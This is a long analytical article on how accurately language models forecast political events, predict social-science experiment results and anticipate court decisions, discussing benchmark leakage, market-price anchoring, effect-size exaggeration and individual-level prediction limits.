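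Limiting a model's searches to a frozen copy of the web doesn't remove what it learned in training. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training cutoff is January 2026, appeared to use knowledge of events after the freeze date when it answered these questions, so the benchmark only suits models with earlier cutoffs. Tao and colleagues raise a subtler problem with the first version of the benchmark, whose search system the new one reuses. That system stored the pages but ranked them with live Google search, which may favour pages that turned out to matter.

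ForecastGym, Tao and colleagues' own benchmark, avoids this by recording results from four search services every two days while a question is still open. Models later read those exact results. This stricter control keeps the test small, at 150 questions from September 2026, and prevents models from choosing their own searches. More than half of the recorded evidence concerns standard sports bets.

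### The price in the prompt

Live tests avoid most leakage, but ForecastBench puts a market price in the prompt. Its organizers run their own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. Dominus found that the typical model scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. The median improvement across 30 matched runs was about 16 points, and 29 of the runs improved. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so the typical baseline model made its forecasts less accurate by adjusting the price.

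Dominus then examined 423,396 settled market forecasts from all kinds of entrants, including outside teams with search tools. Of 527 entries with enough settled questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests at once, which is needed because luck alone would make a few entries appear to beat the market.

Two entries, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017), beat the market before the correction. Dominus argues that these p-values don't need correcting, because others had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. That's reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human baseline from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it had done so well on much the same data.

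For the headline number, Dominus writes that 442 entries did worse than the price in their prompts, but the test compares them with the price on the day forecasts were due. The post doesn't adjust for the difference, although the price in the prompt was ten days older and less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.077. An entry that copied the older price would trail the market by about 0.008 and could easily be one of the 442. Dominus makes a fairer comparison elsewhere, finding that 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, or three-quarters, scored no better than copying the older price would have. This count comes without a significance test.

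None of this proves that the entries copied market prices. A model could also match a price by looking up a newer one or by reaching the same number independently. Independent matches are easy on ForecastBench because half of the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. One anonymous entry came within half a point of the market on 67% of its questions, which looks suspicious, but Dominus acknowledges that a close match doesn't show how a forecast was made. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. The analysis is an unreviewed forum post, but anyone can check it against the open code and data.

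### Information that the price lacks

A forecaster can score worse than a prediction market and still add information to its prices. Suppose the market gives two events probabilities of 50% and 90%, a model gives them 90% and 40%, and both events happen. The market's average Brier score is 0.13 and the model's is 0.185, where lower is better. Moving each market price a quarter of the way toward the model's forecast gives 60% and 77.5%, which improves the market's score to 0.105.

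Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out when this happens. Let g be the existing forecast, f the model's forecast and y the outcome. The combined forecast is g + λ(f − g), where λ is the fraction of the way it moves toward the model. The best λ and the resulting improvement in Brier score are:

λ = −E[(f − g)(g − y)] / E[(f − g)²]

improvement = (E[(f − g)(g − y)])² / E[(f − g)²]

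Here E means the average over all questions. A model helps if its disagreements with the existing forecast tend to point toward the outcome. If those disagreements are unrelated to the existing forecast's errors, the improvement is zero, however often the model disagrees.

Four older open models, without search, made forecasts on 4,974 settled questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts. A combination of all the sources still beat the existing forecasts by 3.35%, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 4.9%.

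The improvement depended on which forecasts the language models were added to. It was nearly zero on Polymarket (0.0004) but about ten times larger on Manifold (0.0037). On 520 questions about economic series and other regularly updated data, adding the models improved the score of a set of standard statistical forecasts from 0.174 to 0.169. Across markets and crowds, the combined forecast moved about 20% of the way toward the models' forecasts where participation was lowest and 3% where it was highest. Prices in a busy market probably already reflect most of what a model could learn from its training data.

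The evidence for any gain is weaker than the first result suggests. On the 1,173 later questions that Tiwari and colleagues set aside as a check, the improvement was 0.0023, with an interval that includes zero. The models also made their forecasts retrospectively, so some memory of the outcomes is possible even though the questions came at least 31 days after each model's cutoff. When the prompt included the existing forecast, the models' contribution fell by about half, which bears directly on ForecastBench. Putting the price in the prompt improves a model's score but may suppress the independent information in its forecast.

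*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, an unreviewed preprint by Vaticinus Research (2026), draws a harsher conclusion from 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It compares how well the market price predicts outcomes alone and when combined with a model's forecast. It measures the improvement as the average gain in the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. Adding a variable always improves the fit a little, even if the variable is pure noise, so the preprint subtracts the gain that noise would produce.

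The remainder is about 0.001 for the models, which would raise a 70% probability on the actual outcome to 70.1%. For superforecasters it is 0.09, which would raise the same 70% to almost 77%. Models from 2026 did no better than those from 2024.

The near-zero figure for models is consistent with the Polymarket result, but the contrast with humans is probably overstated. It is based on 23 superforecasters and 56 market questions from a single round. When Vaticinus Research compared both groups on the same questions, the 95% interval for the gap was 0.004 to 0.177. The superforecasters could also look things up, while most of the models couldn't search for themselves. Outside teams' search systems did somewhat better than the models on their own, but that difference disappears when the teams' best round is excluded.

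The preprint's market price may also be out of date. On nearly the same questions, the preprint gives the market a Brier score of 0.131 and Dominus gives it 0.100, most likely because the preprint uses the older price from the prompt. If so, some of what the superforecasters appeared to add was ten days of news that the newer price already reflected. The two analyses also use the same benchmark, so their agreement about models isn't independent confirmation.

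### Research and judgement

Bench to the Future 2 can separate finding evidence from weighing it. Liptay and colleagues first let each model do its own research. They then gave all four models the same prepared research summaries and no search tool. The Brier scores were:

| Model | Own research | Supplied research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
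| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus won clearly when it could search but fell behind Gemini when it couldn't, so its lead came from finding evidence that the summaries lacked rather than from better judgement. Judgement still matters, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.129 and its predecessor 0.138 with the same summaries and prompt, and research can't explain that difference.

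ForecastGym supports the same conclusion. When four models read the same frozen evidence, three scored between 0.217 and 0.220, where lower is better. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.244, largely because it was overconfident. Events it gave about a 5% chance happened 38% of the time. Changing the search service moved Gemini 3.8 Flash's score by up to 0.043, more than the gap between the best and worst models. The market scored 0.176, better than all four models. On average, the models were as well calibrated as the market but had only about half its resolution.

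Tao and colleagues also looked for the cause in each case where the models trailed the market badly, and attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading. For one album, every search service returned sales projections of at most 46,000 copies, while market prices implied that sales above 50,000 were almost certain. The album sold 61,000. In a case of misreading, all the models had read that the Panama Canal's limits allowed at most 226 transits in a week, but three of them gave a total above 225 a probability of 43 to 60%, compared with the market's 6%. The three-to-one ratio is only rough, because a language model that knew the outcomes sorted the causes, and with hindsight it is easy to name a fact that would have helped.

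For political questions, human forecasters' reviews of Opus's reasoning are more revealing. Liptay and colleagues gave the reviewers 130 of Opus's worst forecasts. Some were inaccurate, and others were much worse than those of a stronger system that FutureSearch built, partly by averaging several runs and correcting known biases. The reviewers thought most of the 130 were good forecasts that had turned out badly, but they found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. Apart from mistakes in forecasting technique, these errors were mostly about what leaders wanted and whether they would do what they had said.

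In October 2025, for example, Nigeria's university lecturers were on a two-week warning strike. The forecasting question was whether their union would begin another strike of at least a week before the end of the year. Opus gave this a 72% chance, relying heavily on the union president's warning that the next phase would be total. He had also said the union would meet again before deciding. Opus had read this but left it out of its final reasoning. The stronger system gave a new strike a 30% chance, based on progress in the negotiations and the union's usual practice of giving the government several weeks' grace. The union suspended its strike and signed an agreement in December.

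Another question was whether Brazil's lower house would pass a long-delayed bill on the circular economy by the end of the year. Opus gave it 30% because the house had repeatedly scheduled the vote without holding it. It made 17 searches about bill numbers and procedure, and none about the UN climate summit that Brazil was to host in November. The government had an obvious reason to want a green law to present there, and the house passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened. In a repeat run, Opus found the summit but still gave only 35%, so better research alone would not have fixed this forecast.

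These cases suggest that an agent can have the best score in its group while misjudging what the people involved want. They don't show how often this happens, because the reviewers read only bad forecasts, and a good probability can also come from bad reasoning. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's emphasis on policy may also explain why so many of the errors concerned leaders' incentives.

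### Profits and one-off events

Someone who takes the scores at face value could reply that a system can't profit from a market by copying its prices, because a trader has to know when the price is wrong and in which direction to make money. This is a good argument, and a long record of real profits after fees would be strong evidence that the system has information not reflected in the price.

The controlled evidence so far is discouraging. Tao and colleagues simulated a trader who bets a dollar on the model's side whenever the model and the market differ by more than five percentage points. All four models lost money if the trader sold two days later, when the next evidence came in, and three of the losses were statistically significant. Holding the bets until the questions settled reduced the losses but didn't remove them. When Gemini 3.8 Flash saw the prices and chose its own trades,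 it made no significant profit either. The test covers only 144 settled questions, so it can't rule out a modest edge for these models, and a better system might still have a large one.

Even a profitable system might have no skill at forecasting politics. It could make money by reacting to headlines faster than a thinly traded market does, or by betting against long shots when their prices are predictably too high. When hundreds of systems trade, some will also profit by luck. Profits would be evidence of political forecasting skill only if they came mainly from political questions and continued after the developer stopped changing the system.

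Results on one-off events are better evidence of forecasting skill, because nobody can look up how often Brazil's legislature passes a particular bill in the weeks before a particular summit. The agents show real skill on Bench to the Future 2, which contains hundreds of such questions and gives no crowd price in its prompts. They do much better than they would by assigning every question the same probability. But one-off events can still resemble others. For example, most bills that have stalled all year will not pass in the next ten weeks. A forecaster who relies on that pattern will usually be right, but will miss a bill that passes because somebody powerful suddenly needs it.

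### What remains

The published figures for Bench to the Future 2 imply an outcome uncertainty of about 0.20, which is what someone who knew only the overall frequency would score. The best single agent scored 0.131 and FutureSearch's stronger system scored about 0.12, though some of that system's lead may come from tuning it on the same questions. That leaves an improvement of roughly 0.07 to 0.08 after removing the overall base rate, the crowd price and most leakage. This improvement still includes whatever a forecaster gains from knowing the usual frequency for each type of question, which could be measured by scoring a baseline that uses only those frequencies.

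Much of the rest of a forecasting score probably comes from reading current news. Without evidence, none of the four models on ForecastGym beat a constant forecast of 50%, and evidence improved their scores by 0.035 to 0.082. Models have very little advantage over a busy prediction market, whose traders read the same news. Among the AI entries on ForecastBench, Cassi's system is the most likely exception.

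Finding and weighing public news is a useful skill, but a model can use it to forecast the council's data-centre vote very well without an organizational map. If it finds a local report that five of the seven members plan to vote yes, it can put the probability of approval at 97%. That forecast doesn't require knowing that four of those five are following the planning director, or that all four would change their votes if she changed her mind.

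## Predicting the results of social-science experiments

Experiments are a cleaner test of social knowledge than most forecasting questions. Newspapers don't report an experiment's result before it is run, and markets don't put a price on it. If the result isn't in the training data either, a model can only predict it from general knowledge of how people respond.

The main evidence comes from a study that Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues published in *Nature* in July 2026. They gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, the materials from 70 survey experiments and compared its predictions with the real results.

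### From simulated answers to a treatment effect

The experiments had 119,330 participants, in nationally representative samples of Americans, and yielded 469 treatment effects. The original researchers had preregistered every experiment, recording their plans before seeing any data. Preregistration makes it harder to leave out treatments that had no effect, so the archive probably has a larger share of small effects than the published literature as a whole.

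GPT-4 simulated the participants' answers instead of estimating the treatment effects directly. Each prompt described a fictional person by age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and ideology, according to *Der berechenbare Mensch*, an article about the study in the German newspaper taz. The prompt also included what real participants in one condition of the experiment had read and the scale on which they had answered. GPT-4 then predicted the fictional person's answer. The researchers repeated this for many fictional people in every condition, averaged the simulated answers within each condition, and subtracted one average from another to get the predicted treatment effect.

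Take the invented experiment with the leaflet about a data centre's tax revenue. Suppose a model simulates four residents under both conditions, scoring their support for the data centre from 0 to 100:

| Simulated resident | Tax leaflet | Other leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Retired Republican without a degree | 70 | 60 |
| Young Democrat with a degree | 55 | 48 |
| Middle-aged independent | 60 | 52 |
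| Middle-aged Republican with a degree | 63 | 56 |
| Average | 62 | 54 |

The predicted effect is 62 − 54 = 8 points. The real averages were 56 and 52, so the real effect was 4 points. The model overestimated support by 6 points in one group and 2 in the other. If it had overestimated both by the same amount, the errors would have cancelled and the predicted effect would have been right.

### A strong correlation with doubled effects

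Ashokkumar and colleagues report that GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The published abstract gives no figure for the correlation. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 preprint by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different archive of 476 effects.

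A correlation of 0.85 is high. A straight line fitted to the predictions would account for about 72% (0.85 squared) of the variation in the measured effects. Even perfect predictions of the true effects would fall short of 100%, because the measured effects contain sampling error. If each condition has 400 participants whose answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a measured effect of 4 points could easily come from a true effect of 2 or 6.

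The sizes of the predicted effects were much less accurate. GPT-4 estimated effects about twice as large as the real ones, as Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, explains in an article for *The Conversation*. The correlation can't reveal this error. Its formula is

r = Cov(predicted, real) / (SD(predicted) × SD(real))

Here Cov is the covariance and SD the standard deviation. Doubling every prediction doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, which leaves r unchanged. Suppose the researchers test four leaflets instead of one:

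| Leaflet | Real effect | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue | 4 | 8 |
| Jobs | 3 | 6 |
| Recycled cooling water | 1 | 2 |
| History of computing | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is a perfect 1, but the average error is 2 points, the same as if every leaflet had been predicted to have no effect. Doubling an effect always produces the same error as predicting zero, because both are off by the size of the effect. Predicting 2 points for every leaflet would give a smaller average error, 1.5 points, without distinguishing between the leaflets at all.

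Whether the exaggeration matters depends on the use. A campaigner picking the best of four leaflets needs only the ranking, but one deciding whether leaflets are worth the printing costs needs the size of the effect, and would expect twice the actual benefit if they relied on GPT-4. Human forecasters also overestimated the effects, taz reports. One plausible reason GPT-4 does so is that the leaflet is the only difference between two prompts, whereas many real participants skim the text and have other things on their minds.

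If the exaggeration were always twofold, a researcher could simply halve every prediction. But she would need real results to know the right factor for a new topic. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study ways of combining simulated answers with answers from real people. In a simple version of the approach, the model simulates a large sample that includes some people the researcher has actually interviewed:

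corrected effect = simulated effect in the large sample − (simulated effect among interviewees − real effect among interviewees)

Suppose the simulated effect is 8 points in the large sample and 9 points among the interviewees, whose real effect is 5. The corrected effect is then 8 − (9 − 5) = 4. This correction uses the interviews to remove the model's bias, and the simulated answers can make the estimate more precise if they track real differences between people.

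A model can also get a high correlation across a whole archive by predicting only a kind of base rate, the typical effect in each experiment. If all the leaflets in one experiment shift opinion by about 10 points and all those in another by about 1, a model that predicts 10 for every leaflet in the first and 1 for every leaflet in the second will have a very high correlation, even though it can't pick the best leaflet in either.

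Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this more stringently with a second archive of 15 *megastudies*, large studies that test many interventions against the same outcome, with 606 effects in total. Knowing which kinds of experiment produce large effects helps a model less here, because it mostly has to tell competing interventions apart, as a campaigner choosing among them would. GPT-4's correlations were lower than in the main archive. Pooled expert forecasts also did worse, and their correlations were comparable to GPT-4's.

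### Checking for memorised results

GPT-4 may have read some of the 70 studies in training, so the researchers separately analyzed those that had not been published or publicly posted by its training cutoff. The correlations remained high. In the preprint, the correlation for unpublished studies was 0.90, slightly above the overall figure. These were a different set of studies and may have been easier to predict, so the higher figure doesn't show that GPT-4 did better without memory. Predictions from well-known open-weight models also correlated strongly with the real effects.

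This is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't reproducing memorized results, but its training data may still have described dozens of similar experiments. Political scientists have repeatedly tested how Americans respond to arguments about taxes, immigration and climate policy, and a new experiment on one of these topics often resembles an old one. Familiarity with earlier experiments is real knowledge, and a human expert would use it too, but it may be of little help in predicting the effects of an intervention unlike any that researchers have tried.

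### Field experiments

In a *field experiment*, researchers change something in people's ordinary lives, for example by giving some families housing vouchers, and measure what those people then do. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested GPT models on 276 papers published in leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024. The best model predicted 78% of the conclusions correctly. An earlier version of the project, *Simulating Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen and Hu, 2024), reported 66%.

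This test has a very different design from the *Nature* study. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, read each paper, extracted the experiment's setting and conclusions, and wrote two false alternatives to each conclusion. If a paper found that housing vouchers reduce employment, the alternatives were that vouchers increase employment and that the two are unrelated. A GPT model then read a description of the experiment without its results and chose among the three statements, repeating this 20 times for each conclusion.

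Chen and colleagues checked the conclusions Claude extracted by hand and discarded 377 of them (23%) because they were incomprehensible or didn't appear in the source paper. They kept the other 1,261 and removed the numbers from 86 of them, so that "increases income by 30%" became "increases income". The test therefore measures only whether a model can predict the direction of an effect.

| Model | Plain question | After naming the decisive factors |
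|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 78% |

Random guessing would score 33%, but that baseline is too easy to beat. Published papers usually report an effect, and policies often work in the direction their designers hoped. Suppose that 90% of the conclusions report an effect and 80% of those effects go in the hoped-for direction. Someone who always chose that direction would be right 72% of the time while knowing only what each policy was for. Chen and colleagues don't report such a baseline or a comparison with human forecasters, so it is hard to tell how much of the 78% reflects knowledge beyond the policies' aims.

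The models also gave very consistent answers, even when they were wrong. Nearly all the attempts were right on 71% of the conclusions and nearly all were wrong on 18%, so the consistent answer was wrong for about one in five of these conclusions. Asking a model the same question 20 times and counting the answers is therefore a poor way to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

Chen and colleagues conclude that their method has trouble with complex social issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The evidence for this is weak. They had Claude label the topic and tone of 955 conclusions (its content filter blocked the rest) and used the labels to explain which conclusions the models got right. Topic alone made no significant difference, though some combinations of topic and tone did. For example, some models were more accurate on positive conclusions about ethnicity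 than on negative ones. But all the labels together explained only 2 to 8% of the variation in accuracy. For GPT-4o with the better prompt, they explained 1.7%, which is no more than chance would produce (p = 0.32).

The check for memorised results is weak too. GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023, and its accuracy was highest on papers from 2024. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that memorisation doesn't explain the accuracy. But economists commonly circulate working papers for years before a journal publishes them, so many results from the 2024 papers were probably online well before the cutoff. Ashokkumar and colleagues avoided this problem by also excluding studies that had been posted publicly.

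Taz describes the *Nature* study's 15 megastudies as involving field experiments, and GPT-4 predicted their results much less accurately than those of the survey experiments. This doesn't conflict with the 78%, because it is easier to predict that job training raises income than to predict which of 20 training programmes raises it most.

### One complex study and many simple ones

Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, compared forecasts from two GPT models and 119 human experts of the effect sizes in a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the results was 0.87 for the averaged expert forecasts, 0.89 for GPT-4's forecasts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5's.

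GPT-4 therefore tied with a group of specialists on a study where its predecessor had almost no skill. But all the effects come from one study, so a model that is right about the study's main theme could predict most of them well. In a follow-up, participants from a university's study pool made more accurate forecasts when they could question a GPT-4 chatbot. According to Bickley, Ashokkumar and colleagues similarly found that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. This means that the model and the people made partly different errors.

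Models do worse when an effect depends on circumstances. An *interaction* occurs when one factor changes the effect of another, for instance when a leaflet about tax revenue persuades homeowners but puts off tenants. A *main effect* is the average effect across both groups. *The AI interviewer* summarises a replication of 154 psychology experiments with simulated participants, in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. This is a serious weakness for politics, because the same argument often has opposite effects on different people. An official who hears that a project will please the mayor may become more or less willing to approve it, depending on how she gets on with the mayor.

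### Training on experimental data

GPT-4 learned about experiments only incidentally, from general text. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, instead trained models directly on individual participants' answers, using 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. On studies left out of this training, the best model, which has 14 billion parameters, matched the distribution of human answers 36% more closely. This shows that a fairly small model can learn something about survey participants that carries over to new studies.

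A model that predicts the distribution of answers well can still miss a treatment effect, however. Suppose real support for the data centre is 56 points with the leaflet and 52 without it. One model predicts 66 and 62, and another predicts 55 and 55. The second model is much closer to the real answers in both conditions but predicts no effect, while the first correctly predicts an effect of four points.

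*When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong* (2026) documents this problem across countries. The study uses models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families to simulate how people's beliefs, policy support and actions respond to 11 interventions. Each simulated person has characteristics such as country, education and political orientation. Simulations that reproduced people's answers more closely were not reliably better at reproducing the effects of the interventions, and countries ranked differently on the two measures.

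Researchers often show that simulated answers match real ones in one setting and then use simulated people in a related setting. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls this a "heuristic" strategy and finds little consensus on what would make simulated participants valid for studying human behaviour. If a model can match the survey answers in a country without matching the treatment effects there, then matching the results of an opinion poll doesn't validate its predictions about persuasion.

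Results on broader benchmarks are also less impressive than those in the *Nature* study. *SimBench* (2025) combines 20 datasets into a standard test of how well models simulate the answers of groups, and scores 45 models on it. Even the best model had limited ability. Each tenfold increase in model size added about the same number of points to the score, so newer, larger models may do better.

*SimBench* also found a trade-off between simulating diverse opinions and the training that makes a model a helpful, well-behaved assistant. An assistant should normally give the best answer every time, while the members of a simulated population should disagree as often as real people do. The models had more trouble simulating specific demographic groups than whole populations. In the *Nature* study, GPT-4 predicted effects broadly well across groups, though Bickley notes that it was somewhat more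 accurate for white and Republican participants.

### Digital twins

A *digital twin* is a model that answers on behalf of one particular person, based on what that person has told researchers about themselves. Accuracy falls sharply at the level of individuals. Morris, Leff and Enns tested four versions of digital twins for Verasight, a company that surveys real people and so has a commercial interest in the result. Their paper, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (2026), reports that in one comparison the error was 6.6 percentage points for the whole population, but 13.8 points among Democrats, 11.7 among Republicans and 10.4 among independents.

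The model's overall estimate can be more accurate than its estimate for any single group because it pulled each group toward an even split, and those errors can offset each other. Suppose a population has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans support a policy. A model that estimates support at 66% and 32% is off by 14 points for Democrats and 12 for Republicans, but its overall estimate of 49% is only one point below the true figure. Someone who checked only the overall figure would think that the model understood public opinion very well.

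In a 2025 article from Stanford, Jacy Anthis lists lack of variety among the weaknesses of simulated participants, along with bias, a tendency to flatter and poor performance in new settings. Lack of variety has little effect on a predicted average, but it makes predictions about people with unusual views much less accurate.

A September 2026 study in *Scientific Reports* tested individual predictions on a larger scale. According to the Brazilian magazine Revista Bula, 1,511 Serbian adults reported how they would react to 56 simulated social-media posts, and 27 models tried to predict whether each person would like, dislike, comment on, share or ignore each post. The models' predictions matched the answers 70.7% of the time on average, and the best model's matched 76.3% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer would have done better, matching 79.3% of the time.

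The researchers then had the models predict only whether a person would like or dislike a post. Two of the best models were right about 67% of the time, while always guessing "like" would have been right almost 70% of the time. But that strategy never identifies a dislike, so raw accuracy understates the models' skill. *Balanced accuracy* averages the shares of likes and dislikes that a model correctly identifies, so always guessing "like" scores 50%. The best models scored about 65.5%. They clearly had some skill at predicting individuals, but not much, and giving them more information about each person barely helped.

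That month, the Science News article *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) came to a similar conclusion about another study, reporting that digital twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they are modelled on.

### The average reader of a text

Across these results, GPT-4 was most accurate when it predicted the average response of many separate people to a piece of text. Individual errors largely cancel in an average, as long as they aren't all in the same direction. When the prediction is about one group, one interaction or one person, fewer errors cancel and accuracy drops.

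A model can predict a group's average answers while knowing little about the individuals in it. Researchers at the Hebrew University and Hadassah Medical School had GPT-4 write two personality questionnaires, one from a psychiatric diagnostic manual and the other from an astrology textbook. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* reports that GPT-4 also predicted the average answer to each question before 600 people responded. Its predictions correlated with the real averages at 0.71 for the psychiatric questions and 0.85 for the astrological ones, but the astrological questions were worse at measuring consistent traits. The researchers caution that predicting average answers doesn't establish that a questionnaire measures differences between people.

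Survey experiments measure people's opinions but rarely have them make a decision in an official capacity and then defend it. The planning director in the invented council might belong to a group whose support for data centres rises by 4 points after reading about tax revenue. But her role requires her to apply the zoning code, and she may recommend against a project that she would welcome as a resident.

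A group's decision also depends on its rules for combining opinions. If five members are in favour and two against, the council approves the data centre under majority rule but refuses it if the law requires six votes, even though the average opinion is the same. Hierarchy matters too. Four of those five members follow the director, so a model can't average their votes as if they were separate responses. If it misjudges her, it gets all four votes wrong in the same direction.

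Field experiments come closer to real institutions because they study employers, schools or households during their ordinary activities, but their conclusions are still mostly averages over many participants. Simulations in which models interact might capture more. Rathje (2024), in *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour*, distinguishes whether groups of chatbots behave like human groups from the better-studied question of whether single chatbots respond like single people. *SimBench* covers only standardised questions and leaves interactive simulation to future work.

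Strategic reaction is perhaps the largest omission. In the leaflet experiment, the residents who read about something else don't know that the tax leaflet exists. In a real campaign, opponents would read it, print their own and ask the director to postpone her recommendation until after the next election. The developer might then offer to pay for a new school. A leaflet that raises support by 4 points in a survey could lose the developer votes in a real campaign, because it gave opponents a reason to organise.

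## Predicting the decisions of courts, central banks and legislatures

Courts, central banks and legislatures, unlike survey experiments, have known members, fixed rules for combining their opinions and usually a public record of how each member voted. They also tend to explain their decisions in writing. An evaluator can therefore separately score predictions of the outcome, each member's vote and the stated reason.

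An ordinary forecasting question, such as whether protests in Niger will rise by 10%, has only one answer to score, while a decision by a nine-member court has at least ten, counting the outcome and each judge's vote. The evaluator can also check whether a model's answers are consistent. For example, any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block a resolution by voting against it, so a model that expects Russia to vote against a draft and the Council to adopt it hasn't applied the rules.

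Stated reasons call for more caution because members choose them for an audience. A councillor who opposes a data centre because his brother lives next door will probably talk about traffic. A model that predicts this has learned which arguments are acceptable on that council, but it may not have learned why he voted no.

### Right outcome, wrong votes

Suppose nine judges decide 5–4 to overturn a ruling, with judges A to E in the majority. Two models predicted the votes beforehand:

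| | Votes to overturn | Outcome | Votes predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual decision | A, B, C, D, E | Overturned 5–4 | |
| Model X | A, F, G, H, I | Overturned 5–4 | 1 of 9 |
| Model Y | A, B, C, D | Upheld 5–4 | 8 of 9 |

Model X predicted the outcome correctly but got eight of the nine judges' votes wrong. Model Y got only judge E's vote wrong, but because the decision was 5–4, that error made its predicted outcome wrong too. An evaluator who scored only the outcome would prefer Model X, even though Model Y predicted the judges' votes far better.

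Testing on more cases doesn't necessarily fix this. If the court overturns most of the rulings it reviews, a model that always predicts "overturn" will be right about most outcomes, even if it wrongly predicts which judges will be in the majority.

### The Supreme Court before language models

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, built a statistical model that predicts whether each US Supreme Court justice will vote to reverse the lower court. They tested it on decisions from 1816 to 2015, using only information from before each decision to predict it. The majority of the predicted votes gave the predicted outcome of the case. The model's inputs came from a database of the Court's cases and included the justice's identity, the legal issue, the lower court the case came from, and how often the justice had previously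 voted to reverse or had dissented. The inputs did not include legal arguments.

The hardest baseline to beat was a rule that always guesses the most common result of the previous ten terms:

| | Case outcomes | Individual votes |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | 70.2% | 71.9% |
| Most common result of the last ten terms | 67.5% | 66.2% |

The model's advantage was 5.7 percentage points on votes but only 2.7 on outcomes. Its mistakes also seem to have clustered in particular cases, where it probably mispredicted most of the justices' votes. If a model predicted each vote correctly 72% of the time and its errors were independent, it would correctly predict 92% of unanimous nine-member decisions. Close votes would lower its overall accuracy, but probably not to the observed 70.2%.

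An even simpler rule among court-watchers is to always guess "reverse". It would have correctly predicted about 63% of outcomes in the last 35 terms of the study, but only about 40% over the full two centuries. After John Roberts became Chief Justice in 2005, the statistical model performed worse relative to both simple rules. Katz and colleagues thought the Court might have become less predictable.

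Adding information about the hearing gave similar accuracy. *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* (2023) used a separate model for each justice, based on what people said in oral argument, and correctly predicted 73% of individual votes in the 1998 to 2015 terms. This was more accurate than always predicting a win for the side bringing the appeal, which is a strong baseline because the court reverses about 60% of the time.

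Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, in *Justice blocks and predictability of US Supreme Court votes* (2012), achieved much higher accuracy without using the law or the content of the case. They predicted each justice's vote from the votes of the other eight and the Court's past record. *DRAssist* (2025) gives the method's accuracy as 83%. It outperformed legal experts, who in an earlier study of the 2002 term had mispredicted 34.7% of even the unanimous decisions.

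Predicting a justice's vote from the other eight shows how closely it is tied to who votes with whom, but it isn't a forecast, because nobody has those eight votes in advance. Knowing who votes together also doesn't reveal which side a bloc will take. Some of the models in *The Utility of Text* (2014), a study of legal briefs, can divide the justices into two likely camps but can't tell which camp favours which party. A forecaster who divides the Court perfectly and then guesses the direction will get either all nine votes right or all nine wrong.

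### Language models and individual justices

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether ten current language models could predict the positions of individual justices in 110 Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. Each model made two predictions per case, one for the author of the majority opinion and one for the author of the dissent. For each prediction, the model received the facts, the central legal question and a profile of the justice that omitted the justice's name, and it predicted whether the justice had answered the question yes or no.

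Language models had compiled the profile from the justice's earlier opinions. It placed the justice on 14 scales, such as whether a law's text matters more than its purpose and whether courts should defer to the government. For comparison, the researchers also ran the test without a profile. The prompts about the two authors were then identical, but the correct answers were opposite, so a model that gave the same answer to both would score 50%.

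| | Majority authors | Dissenting authors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile, average of ten models | 91% | 9% | 50% |
| With profile, average of ten models | 83% | 41% | 62% |
| With profile, Gemini 3.7 Flash (best overall) | 89% | 53% | 71% |

Without a profile, the models gave the same answer as the Court 91% of the time, compared with 57% for always giving the more common answer. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recalled the published rulings. This is plausible, since the newest cases date from June 2025 and the models from 2026.

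The profiles clearly helped, since meaningless ones would have left the models' combined accuracy at about 50%, even if they had pulled the models away from the remembered ruling. But the models still got the dissenters wrong more often than right. Dissenters are the harder test of whether a model understands an individual, because it can't get them right by remembering what the Court did. The 83% accuracy for majority authors can't be used to estimate how well these models would forecast an undecided case.

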